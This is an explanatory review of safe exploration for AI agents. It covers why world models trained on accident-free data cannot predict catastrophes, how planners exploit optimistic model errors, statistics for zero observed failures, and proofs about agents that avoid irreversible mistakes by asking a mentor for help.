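# Learning world models of catastrophes an agent must never experience

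## Why an agent's data contain no catastrophes, and what its world model then lacks

A world model is a learned model that predicts an environment's next states or observations from past ones and a proposed action. Engineers build world models into robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs so that these systems can compare courses of action before taking one. The models learn from data that record only actions some person or machine has taken. Some systems must never cause a catastrophe, even during training, where a catastrophe is an outcome that is irreparable or unacceptable even once. A system that has met this standard has no catastrophes in its own records, so its world model has had no examples of what leads to one.

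AI researchers treat this problem as part of safe exploration, the study of how a machine can learn by acting without doing irreversible harm. The proposed remedies all rely on something outside the agent's own experience: human judgment, hand-written rules, simulators, cautious assumptions, or accidents that happened to others.

### Agents, world models and planning

Most of this work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns from the results of its own actions. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Designers set up the reward so that higher totals mean better performance. This setup is called a Markov decision process. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) defines it by five items: the set of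 states, the set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent's rule for picking an action in each state is called its policy.

A real robot rarely has access to the full state, because its cameras have blind spots. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a world model in two steps. The model first condenses the history of observations and actions into an internal state. It then uses that state and a candidate action to predict a probability distribution over the next internal state and observation, the reward, and possibly a safety cost. A policy outputs only an action and a value function outputs only the expected total reward, so neither describes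 what will happen.

An agent can plan with such a model by imagined rollouts. The planner proposes a sequence of actions, runs the model forward one step at a time, and adds up the predicted rewards to get the predicted return. It repeats this for many sequences, executes the first action of the sequence with the highest predicted return, and plans again from the resulting state. The survey *World Models* (2026) also describes a second use, in which the agent trains a policy inside imagined rollouts and then acts without further search. A faulty model is still a problem in the second use, because the trained policy can retain the rollouts' biases.

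The running example is a warehouse robot that carries pallets between shelves and trucks. One side of the building is a loading dock with an open edge about a metre above the yard. The robot's state includes its position, speed and load, and the condition of the floor. Its actions set speed and steering, and its reward is the number of deliveries per hour. The catastrophe is a fall from the dock. OSHA's *Powered Industrial Trucks (Forklift) eTool*, an online guide from the US workplace-safety regulator, lists falling off the edge and skidding on wet or icy surfaces among the hazards of such docks, and warns that a fall in a forklift can be fatal. In a year of work, the robot has never come within two metres of the edge.

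### Why the records are clean

A model's coverage is the set of states and actions represented in its training data. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for driving models. The robot's coverage includes the aisles but stops two metres short of the drop. If the robot keeps working under the same policy, it will collect more data from the aisles and none from the edge.

Driving logs, for example, contain few crashes because crashes are rare, nobody can responsibly stage many of them on public roads, and the drivers who record the data brake or swerve before most conflicts turn into collisions. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that the logs under-represent danger and that the risky encounters they do include almost always end safely. A model therefore learns what follows danger almost entirely from cases that turned out well.

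The same paper measured the effect on two existing driving models, Vista and GEM, using 100 dashcam scenes that ended in a collision involving the recording car. Each model was given the camera image from half a second before impact and the path the car actually drove. Vista generated a collision in 9 of the scenes and GEM in 12. In many of the other generated videos, the recording car slowed or left the path it was supposed to follow, or the two vehicles moved in step so that the gap never closed. In some, the other vehicle vanished. A third model, trained on routine driving plus real accident videos, generated the collision in 86 scenes. It produced a collision in only 8% of collision-free clips from the same video collection, against 2% for the other two, so it was not simply predicting crashes everywhere. The accident videos may not explain the whole difference, because the third model's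 training also gave extra weight to the image regions around other road users, and its accident clips came from the same collection as the test scenes. Still, the two models trained without accidents mostly failed to generate the collision even half a second before impact, when little about the future is uncertain.

An agent that learns without a world model is no better off. Saunders and colleagues write that such an agent, if it has no prior knowledge, will avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one. A world model can remove the need to try the action first, but only if its predictions hold in situations the agent has not encountered.

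### Two models that no safe record can separate

Suppose two world models of the warehouse differ only in what they predict past the edge of the dock. The first predicts that the floor continues, and the second predicts that a robot crossing the edge falls.

The robot's record is a list of transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the state that followed. The likelihood of the record under a model is the probability that the model assigns to those outcomes, which is a product with one factor per transition:

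P(s′₁ | s₁, a₁) × P(s′₂ | s₂, a₂) × … × P(s′ₙ | sₙ, aₙ)

The robot has never crossed the edge, so every factor is the same under both models, and the ratio of the two likelihoods is exactly 1. (The probability that the robot chose each action belongs in the full calculation too, but it is also the same under both models and cancels.) Bayes' rule in its odds form then gives:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = prior odds

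If the engineer starts with even odds between floor and drop, the odds will still be even after ten billion deliveries. The deliveries don't change the engineer's belief about the edge, whatever that belief was at the start.

The argument covers only models that agree on every visited transition, and many rival hypotheses do not. If the robot's camera has recorded a box sliding off the dock and landing in the yard, a model that predicts floor past the edge gave that observation a very low probability, so the recording is strong evidence against it. Extending this evidence to the robot requires assuming that a robot falls as a box does, which the robot's own driving record doesn't test. For a neural network, nobody writes such assumptions down. Many different functions fit the training data equally well, and the architecture and training procedure act as a prior by determining which of them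 the network computes.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) faced the same gap in the data in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, where they tried to reconstruct what a car's camera would have captured had the car driven differently in a recorded episode. Real driving data never contain the answer, because each episode unfolds under only one action. The same video could have been recorded whether a parked bus hid road, a kerb or another car. Any completion that fits the video is admissible, so their method leaves the choice to a driving world model's prior.

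### Why a planner is drawn to the gap

An error about the far side of the edge does harm only if the robot acts on it. Planning makes the robot likely to act on it, because the planner selects the route with the highest predicted return and so favors optimistic errors over pessimistic ones. Suppose the best route to a truck takes 40 seconds through the aisles, where the model is accurate, but the model treats the floor as continuous and predicts 25 seconds for a straight line across the open corner of the dock. The planner selects the straight line. If the model instead wrongly put a wall in a clear aisle, the planner would avoid that aisle and the robot would lose a little time.

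Qu and colleagues state this formally. Write J(a) for the predicted return of plan a, T(a) for its true return, and e(a) = J(a) − T(a) for the model's error. Let c be the plan that the planner chooses and b the plan that is truly best. The planner chose c because J(c) is at least J(b), and substituting T + e for J on both sides gives:

e(c) ≥ e(b) + [T(b) − T(c)]

Suppose the model's errors average to zero for every fixed plan. The average of e(b) is then zero, so the expected error at the chosen plan is at least as large as the expected loss from choosing it, which is never negative. Statisticians call this effect the optimizer's curse. With 100 equally good plans and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one unit, the plan with the highest prediction looks on average about 2.5 units better than it is. Even this generous assumption fails for a model trained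 on safe logs, because the model tends to underestimate danger.

A second result in the same paper bounds the loss by the sizes of the errors at just two plans, the chosen one and the best one. The loss can therefore be large even if the model is accurate on average over its training data, since the chosen plan may lie outside those data. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) similarly notes that when a planner minimizes a predicted cost, nothing in the objective keeps it near the actions represented in training, and repeated optimization concentrates on sequences where the model's error makes the predicted cost too low. More search can therefore lead to worse plans. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example* (2026) cites earlier work by Boney and colleagues in which the true return fell over successive rounds of planning while the predicted return stayed high. Some planners are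 less prone to this than others, and some researchers have called the cross-entropy method, a common planner that samples many plans and refines the best, comparatively robust to model error.

The obvious precaution is to restrict the planner to actions that are well covered in its data, but Qu and colleagues note that the agent can then hardly do better than the driving in those data. A safety check inside the model doesn't help either if the model has no drop in it. Wang and colleagues observe that a planner may report no violations because the model omits the event that would have been one.

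### What a clean record is worth

A long run of safe deliveries is still evidence that falls are rare, and it gives an upper bound on their probability. Suppose each delivery has the same unknown probability p of a fall, independent of the others. The probability of n safe deliveries is then (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this equals 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n. After 10,000 safe deliveries, it is about 3 in 10,000.

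Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who report complication rates of zero. If robots fell at the rate given by the bound, a fleet of 1,000 making 100 deliveries each per day would have 30 falls daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million deliveries without a fall.

In classical statistics, the "95%" means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of observing no failures would be at most 5% (*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, 2019). It is not the probability that the rate is below the bound, which would require a prior. Under a uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, n safe trials lead to a Beta(1, n + 1) distribution for p, with mean 1/(n + 2). After 10,000 safe deliveries,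 the estimated chance of a fall on the next one is therefore 1 in 10,002. Under the same distribution, the chance of completing m further deliveries safely is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so the robot has only about an even chance of repeating its clean run of 10,000.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that these figures depend heavily on the prior. Statisticians use several priors meant to express ignorance. The choice among them hardly matters with ordinary data, but after ten trials with zero events it can put the Bayesian 95% limit anywhere from just above zero to 0.238. Background knowledge also changes the limit. In the paper's example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent and none has a serious reaction, which gives a 3/n bound of 1.8%. An analyst who starts from the known risk of the old agent, 0.15%, with moderate confidence,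 gets a 95% limit of 0.11%.

All these numbers measure the failure rate of one policy under one set of conditions. The robot's year without a fall is evidence of how often it falls when it keeps two metres from the edge. The probability of a fall if it drives over the edge is close to 1, but the robot can't learn this from any number of deliveries in the aisles. A learning agent also changes its policy with each update, so its earlier record may not apply to the new policy.

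*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much a safe record still counts as evidence when the operating conditions change but the system does not. Its example is an autonomous vehicle that has driven safely through winter and now faces summer in the same city. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous and, for each season, 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 scenarios. In the worst case over all priors that fit those judgments, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count for only as much as about 120 failure-free summer ones, and adding more winter driving eventually stops helping. Both results are specific to those inputs.

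### Boundary, consequence and valuation

The robot lacks three pieces of knowledge. The first is the boundary, meaning which actions in which states lead to the hazard. The second is the consequence, which is that the robot tips, drops a metre and lands on whatever or whoever is below. The third is the valuation, which is that this outcome is unacceptable rather than merely undesirable, as a slow delivery would be.

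An agent can have one of these parts without the others. A painted line supplies only the boundary, so a robot that stops at painted lines is safe on this dock but not on an unpainted mezzanine. A physics simulator can supply the consequence, but a model that predicted the fall in every detail might still assign it a high value, because falling is a quick way into the yard and the recorded rewards counted only deliveries. A large penalty for falling corrects that value, but it has no effect if the model never predicts a fall.

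Observation could in principle reveal the boundary and the consequence, which are facts about the environment, but the valuation comes from people. Saunders and colleagues therefore don't formally define "catastrophic" and apply it to any action that the human overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances. In one of their tests, on the video game Pong, they treated moving the agent's paddle near the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe. This is harmless in the ordinary game, and an agent could model the game's dynamics perfectly without learning that it was forbidden.

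The boundary is harder to supply when the fatal decision comes early. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe locally avoidable if the agent can still avert it by changing its last action beforehand. In Pong, letting the paddle get too close to the bottom of the screen is locally avoidable, because the paddle can always move up at the last moment. Losing a point is often non-local, because the decisive error may come hundreds of frames before the ball passes the paddle.

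Both kinds can occur on the dock. A robot moving at 2 metres per second on dry concrete (friction coefficient 0.6) stops in about 0.3 metres, so an overseer or an automatic brake can wait until it is nearly at the edge. On ice (coefficient 0.05), the same robot needs about 4 metres. If it is 3 metres from the edge and heading straight for it, braking can no longer prevent the fall, although nothing visible has gone wrong. Recognizing imminent danger is therefore enough on dry concrete, but preventing the fall on ice requires predicting it several steps ahead, from a state that looks ordinary. That prediction depends on the part of the world model that safe data leave unconstrained.

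### The dilemma and the proposed ways out

The best-known statement of the dilemma is in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). To learn about its environment, an agent must sometimes take actions that do not look best on current information. It knows least about the consequences of these actions, and outside a video game a bad one may destroy the agent or leave it unable to recover. Theorists have since formalized versions of this dilemma as impossibility proofs. Amodei and colleagues were more hopeful because they thought a little prior knowledge is often enough to choose the safer action, as in the question "should I buy a tiger, or buy a book about tigers?"

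Engineers often supply that knowledge by hand, for instance by programming a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues say this works when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. They doubt it would work for an agent running a power grid, where nobody can list every failure in advance.

They describe several more general routes. Designers can replace average reward with a criterion that gives weight to the worst outcomes, so that uncertainty about whether an action is safe counts against taking it. Expert demonstrations can show the agent good behaviour and reduce its need to explore. The agent can make its mistakes in a simulator and act more conservatively in the real world. It can explore freely inside a region where even the worst action does limited or reversible harm. It can also take risks from which a trusted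 policy could still recover, as when a pilot permits a dive that leaves room to pull up. A person can check dangerous-looking actions before the agent takes them, if these are few enough and slow enough for a person to judge.

More recent work collects the missing failures. Qu and colleagues let weaker drivers crash in simulation while an expert policy labels what each should have done. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* takes its failures from videos of other people's accidents.

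## Proofs about trial and error, and about learners that can ask for help

Amodei and colleagues hoped that a little prior knowledge would usually let an agent explore safely. Theorists have since proved that an agent with no prior knowledge cannot be safe by trial and error alone, but that it can become nearly as safe as a trusted guide if it may ask that guide for help. The proofs are about idealised learners, so their value for a real robot depends on whether their assumptions hold for it.

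### Heaven or Hell

The simplest of these results needs two actions and two environments. In one environment, action 1 leads to the highest reward forever and action 2 to the lowest reward forever. In the other, the actions are swapped. A learner facing its first choice has no data, so it must behave the same way in both. If it picks action 1 with probability q, it ends up in the bad state with probability 1 − q in one environment and q in the other, so the probability is at least one half in at least one of them. The first choice is final, so the learner can't use what it learns from the outcome. Marcus Hutter described this pair of environments in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* and concluded, "No single system can perform well in both environments". *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim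 and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

Learning theorists score an agent by its regret, the gap between its performance and that of a reference policy, such as the best possible one. They usually count learning as successful if regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, because the average loss per step then shrinks to zero. If the good state gives a reward of 1 per step and the bad state gives 0, a wrong first choice loses one unit of reward on every later step. Every learner therefore has an expected regret of roughly T/2 or more in at least one of the two environments. Kosoy (2019) makes the same point in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* using what she calls a trap, a state that the agent can enter but never leave.

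Most theorems about reinforcement learning avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes. Many rely on the assumption that the agent can always get from any state to any other, or that it is reset to the start at regular intervals. Others measure regret only from the state the agent has already reached, so an agent trapped in a terrible state where every action is equally bad has zero regret.

### Curiosity and the trap

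Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, showed that even this forgiving standard is dangerous. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best achievable from its current situation. They proved that, for any event, such an agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it.

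Here, an event stays "accessible" if some recognisable situation keeps recurring and a fixed, computable way of acting for k steps from that situation would cause the event with probability at least ε > 0. For the warehouse robot, the situation might be "on the dock, facing the yard" and the way of acting "drive straight ahead for five seconds".

The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose the robot has driven at the edge nine times and will never do so again. Some computable environment behaves identically to the real one up to this point but gives the maximum reward forever after a tenth attempt. The robot can't rule that environment out from its record, and if it were in that environment, never making the tenth attempt would keep its reward permanently below the best achievable. An agent that is optimal in the long run in every computable environment must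 therefore make the tenth attempt, and by the same argument the eleventh, and so on. Each attempt causes the event with probability at least ε, so the probability that N separate attempts all fail to cause it is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which goes to zero as N grows. If ε is 1%, this probability is below 0.7% after 500 attempts.

The theorem assumes that the agent's expected future reward never approaches the maximum in the real environment, which Cohen and colleagues call the "No Heaven" assumption. An agent that was already receiving nearly maximal reward forever would have nothing to gain from another attempt. Under the assumption, the agent can still receive maximal reward infinitely often, but not nearly all the time. Cohen and colleagues also reviewed three existing agents with optimality guarantees of this kind and found that they try everything even when the assumption fails.

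The theorem gets its title from the event "the agent is destroyed". Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave destruction undefined, since the proof works for any event. Destruction could mean that all later rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect anything. If destruction becomes inaccessible instead, they call the agent incapacitated, reasoning that a person or an autopilot that could no longer cause its own destruction would have lost most of its other abilities too. They accept that "incapacitated" would not suit a chess program.

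The result is similar for a weaker kind of agent, which approaches the optimum only on average over time. Each event either happens or stops being regularly accessible. But these results describe the limit of infinite time and don't give a date by which the accident will occur. They also don't apply to agents that give up on eventual optimality. In one example in the paper, a Bayesian agent can take a sure reward of 0.5 per step or try an alternative that gives a reward of 1 from some unknown date onward, or perhaps never. Trying the alternative at the start is worthwhile. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward is 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, less than the sure 0.5, so the agent stops trying for good and may miss a large total reward. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether jumping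 from high enough would let him fly, and being bothered that he could never safely find out.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

The same paper's remedy is an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor, a person or trusted policy that can act for the agent or show it what to do. Mentee has a probability distribution over world models and another over the mentor's policy. It mostly takes the actions with the highest expected reward under those beliefs. At random moments it hands control to the mentor, more often when it expects the mentor's actions to change its beliefs a lot. Mentee's initial beliefs leave only a finite amount of information to gain, so the probability of a handover goes to zero. In the long run, Mentee's expected reward matches or exceeds the mentor's.

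Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid. Each cell held a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and more than the three optimal-in-the-limit agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. It also had help from its starting model. Every agent in the test started with a model in which each cell was empty, a wall, a reward dispenser or a trap, so Mentee's model already included traps and lacked only their locations.

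The guarantee covers only exploration. Cohen and colleagues warn that if Mentee's world model generalizes badly, it could still reach a state of destruction while pursuing reward.

### A model in which only survival counts

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent without a world model. The agent acts for T rounds. In round t it receives an input xₜ, which describes its situation with n numbers, and either takes an action yₜ or asks a mentor for help. If asked, the mentor reveals the action that their fixed policy πᵐ prescribes for that input, and the agent takes it.

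Each action has a payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) between 0 and 1. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of getting through all T rounds is the product of the payoffs:

μ₁(x₁, y₁) × μ₂(x₂, y₂) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T)

Small risks lower a product of payoffs much more than they lower the sums and averages used in ordinary learning theory. An agent that is 99.99% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds. The agent never observes its payoffs, because in the real world it can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was.

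Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's, on the same sequence of inputs:

R_T = ∏ μₜ(xₜ, πᵐ(xₜ)) − ∏ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ)

Plaut and colleagues want the expected value of R_T to go to zero as T grows, even in the worst case. This is much stricter than requiring the average per step to go to zero, because it limits the total extra risk over the whole run. It is possible only because the designer fixes T beforehand and makes the agent more careful for longer runs. They also want the number of questions to grow more slowly than T, so that the agent eventually works mostly alone.

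The agent can't ask about every input, so it needs a way to carry answers over from one to another. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. For some constant L and any two inputs x and x′,

|μₜ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μₜ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

where ‖x − x′‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance. The left side is the change in safety at x when the agent replaces the mentor's action for x with the mentor's action for x′. If L is 0.01 per metre and the robot borrows an answer from a spot 10 cm away, the borrowing costs it at most one chance in a thousand. The assumption compares only actions that the mentor would take somewhere, so it puts no limit on how dangerous other actions are.

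### Constant questions or near-certain catastrophe

Local generalization isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the number of questions an algorithm asks grows more slowly than T, its worst-case regret goes to 1, the maximum, so there are problems where the mentor is certain to survive and the agent will almost certainly die. This holds even if the agent knows L and the whole sequence of inputs in advance.

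The construction divides the inputs, which are numbers between 0 and 1, into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe. The other carries a small risk, which is highest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its borders. Since both actions are safe at every border, knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent identify it in the next, and the agent has to guess in any section where it hasn't asked for help.

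With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and L = 1, a wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. An agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored and guesses wrong in about half of them, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. The risks add up to 11.25, so the agent's chance of survival is about e^(−11.25), or roughly 1 in 77,000. The danger comes from the accumulation of risks that are each too small to notice.

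The number of sections must lie between the number of questions and the number of rounds. If there were as many sections as rounds, each mistake would reduce the chance of survival so little that even an agent that was always wrong would survive with probability at least about e^(−L/2).

### When occasional questions are enough

The construction works because the mentor's policy can follow any pattern across the sections. Suppose instead that the agent knows the mentor's policy belongs to a limited class. Learning theorists measure the size of such a class by its VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class contains every possible combination of actions. The rules "brake when the edge is nearer than c metres", for all values of c, have VC dimension 1, because at any single distance some of them brake and others don't, but none brakes at three metres and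 drives on at one.

A second measure, the Littlestone dimension, is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on even the best learner by choosing each input after seeing what the learner has done so far. It is infinite for the braking rules, because the adversary can keep asking about the middle of the range in which c might lie, halving the range each time. Plaut and colleagues' positive theorem requires either a finite Littlestone dimension or a finite VC dimension together with "smooth" inputs, meaning they come from distributions that don't concentrate too heavily on any small region.

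Before it starts, the algorithm replaces the policy class with a finite set of policies that approximates it and gives each an equal weight. In each round it then does the following:

1. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor for the sake of training and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. It selects a policy, normally at random in proportion to the weights, and notes the action that this policy proposes.
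3. It searches the stored answers in which the mentor took that same action and finds the one whose input is nearest to the current input.
4. If the nearest one is further away than a set radius, the agent asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The weighting, a standard method called Hedge, limits how often the agent departs from what the mentor would have done. The distance test limits the harm of each departure, because local generalization implies that an action borrowed from within the radius does harm of at most L times the radius. A smaller radius makes mistakes less harmful but questions more frequent. With the radius that Plaut and colleagues choose, the bound on expected regret shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), apart from a logarithmic factor, and the share of rounds with questions also goes to zero. Any class of policies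 that is learnable when mistakes are harmless is therefore also learnable when they are fatal, as long as the agent can ask for help.

### Irreversible dynamics and the price of dimension

A warehouse robot must do more than survive, and its actions also determine which situations it faces next. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could earn high reward in a Markov decision process with irreversible actions and a single attempt. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues showed that it can, in environments with infinitely many states, no resets, and some states from which the agent cannot return. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and then acts independently. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the regret is T − 1.

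The proof combines three results. The first converts an algorithm that learns from constant feedback into one that learns from random questions. The second adds the distance test, which turns that into an algorithm that avoids catastrophe. The third shows that if the same algorithm's extra risk of catastrophe over T rounds is at most R, its regret in the decision process is at most (T + 1) × R.

This last step works because the agent never sees its payoffs. Its behaviour therefore doesn't depend on them, and the safety guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues choose payoffs that encode the environment's transition probabilities, so the guarantee limits how far the agent's states can drift from those the mentor would have visited. The dynamics must also satisfy local generalization, meaning that the mentor's action for one state leads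 to nearly the same outcomes as the mentor's action for a similar state.

Both the regret and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a run of a million steps gives these values:

| Dimensions (n) | Exponent | T^exponent for T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | about 32,000 |
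| 10 | 21/22 | about 534,000 |
| 100 | 201/202 | about 934,000 |

The random training questions alone reach these figures on average, and the questions about unfamiliar states can only add to them, so the figures for the number of questions aren't just loose upper limits. With ten dimensions the mentor answers on more than half of all steps, and a camera image has many thousands of dimensions. So many questions are needed because familiar cases must cover the whole space, and the number needed to cover it grows exponentially with its dimension. Irreversibility doesn't seem to be the source of the difficulty, since an earlier regret bound by Ortner and Ryabko, for problems where every error is recoverable, has the same exponent, as Plaut and colleagues point out. Plaut and colleagues call their algorithm unready for practical use and suggest that starting from an existing data set could greatly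 reduce the number of questions.

### An advisor who is always safe and sometimes right

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning assumes a finite list of N hypotheses and finitely many states and actions. Each hypothesis specifies how the environment behaves and how the advisor, Kosoy's term for the mentor, acts in it. The advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap and must take the best action with at least some small probability in every state.

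At the start of each time interval, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans the best policy for it. Before each action, the agent checks whether the advisor would never take that action in the current state under any hypothesis it still considers possible. If there is such a hypothesis, the agent delegates the step to the advisor and observes what happens. Otherwise, it takes the action itself. If the true hypothesis is among those it checked, the action is safe, because the real advisor sometimes takes it too and never enters traps. The agent drops hypotheses that have become very improbable, so there is a small risk that it drops the true one.

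Kosoy measures the planning horizon by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For a horizon of a million steps, the bounds on regret and delegations are on the order of 32,000 and 32, ignoring constant factors. Those factors grow roughly as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so a hundred hypotheses multiply both figures by about a thousand.

Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, whereas Plaut and colleagues compare their agent only with its mentor. Kosoy's agent can therefore far outperform its advisor. In a problem with no traps, for example, an advisor that acts at random meets her requirements, but an agent that always delegated to it would do badly. Plaut and colleagues object that real environments have an unlimited number of states and that no agent sees exactly the same one twice.

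### Mentors who make mistakes

The mentor's quality limits all these guarantees. If the mentor has a one-in-three chance of causing a catastrophe over the whole run, an agent with zero regret has the same chance. Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better not to build the application. Their mentor must also always give the same answer to the same input, which a tired human supervisor may not do.

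The mentor only needs to know something safe to do, and does not have to be a good judge of danger. Cohen and colleagues note that a person may never carry out some complicated and dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is unfamiliar, yet be unable to recognize the danger when a machine proposes it. An overseer who blocks dangerous actions does have to recognize them. Saunders and colleagues studied this kind of oversight and measured how much human time it takes.

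Several mentors can partly make up for the weaknesses of one. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, proved that a pessimistic agent with a set of mentors eventually does at least about as well as the best mentor at almost all times. The agent's safety guarantee still depends on the mentors, because it rules out only certain simple kinds of event that no mentor has ever triggered.

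How a learner treats advice also matters. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) considers a learner that takes every sample from an expert as evidence about the best action. If the expert sometimes errs or deliberately misleads, that learner updates its beliefs on a false premise. A learner that can disagree with its expert can do far better. *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found this in a simulated crossing of a frozen lake, where a third of the cells were holes and the slippery ice turned the commanded acceleration sideways 30% of the time. The expert planned the shortest path without accounting for slipping and never reached the far side. A learner that could depart from the expert's route crossed in 98.5% of episodes, while three other ways of using the same expert succeeded in between 0% and 28%. The learner could correct its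 expert because falling into a hole only ended the episode, but the agents in this section cannot assume that their mistakes are recoverable.

### Sharp edges and suitable encodings

Local generalization is least plausible near the edge of the dock. Suppose the robot moves forward in steps of 5 cm. At 6 cm from the edge, another step is safe and the mentor takes it, but at 4 cm the same step puts a wheel over the side, so the mentor stops. Using the mentor's 6 cm action at 4 cm changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe from about 1 to about 0, so L must be at least 50 per metre. Two positions on either side of the critical point can be arbitrarily close, so no finite L is large enough if the edge is perfectly sharp. The regret bounds are proportional to L, so they become useless well before L becomes infinite.

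Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues proved that no learner with a limited number of questions can do this in general, even with a finite VC dimension and smooth inputs.

Plaut and colleagues respond to the problem of sharp edges by saying that the n numbers needn't be physical coordinates. Suppose the risk of cancer jumped for any spot on an X-ray larger than 3 mm. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would differ greatly in risk, so an encoding by size alone would violate the assumption. A better encoding would place the two far apart. They add that it is enough for some suitable encoding to exist. The agent needs to know only how far the current input is from the nearest relevant stored case, not the encoding or L.

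This reply makes the assumption more plausible but the distance measurement much harder. A measure that puts 6 cm and 4 cm far apart, while treating 60 cm and 58 cm as close, already contains information about where the boundary is, which is one of the things the robot was supposed to learn. For the icy dock, the measure would also have to account for speed and friction. If the robot's sensors can't distinguish ice from dry concrete, no encoding of its inputs can separate the two. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that they assume full observability, and that measuring these distances perfectly is like having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs, which remains a major open problem.

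### Do trained agents know when to ask?

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a trained agent notices unfamiliar situations in the video game CoinRun. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the agent learned to run right. In the test the coin could be anywhere, and the agent tended to jump over it and run on to the wall. A second agent, trained on the test levels, served as the mentor.

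The researchers first had the agent ask for help whenever it was unsure which action to take. It did better than with no help, but it asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. They then used an anomaly detector, Deep SVDD, on either the game image or the agent's internal representation of it. This worked better, but an agent that asked at random moments did about as well as the detector and significantly better than the methods based on uncertainty.

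The researchers also trained a component on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask, and it outperformed every other method, which shows that much better timing was possible. A version that received the game image asked on 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and never otherwise. A version that received only the original agent's internal representation asked less often with the coin in view (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and seems to have relied on ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's representation contained no information about the coin, because the agent could collect every reward during training without detecting it.

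This result comes from one game and one training algorithm, and missing a coin is not a catastrophe. But the warehouse robot could lose information in the same way. During a year of deliveries at least two metres from the edge, its reward never depends on seeing the edge. A network trained on those deliveries may not represent the edge, and the approach to the drop would then count as familiar under a distance computed from the network's features.

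### When nobody is available to ask

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing. In each round the agent either abstains, for a reward of zero, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing can gain at most 1 but lose any amount. The policy is known to be beneficial for one central input, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that input. Distance from the centre therefore measures how unfamiliar an input is.

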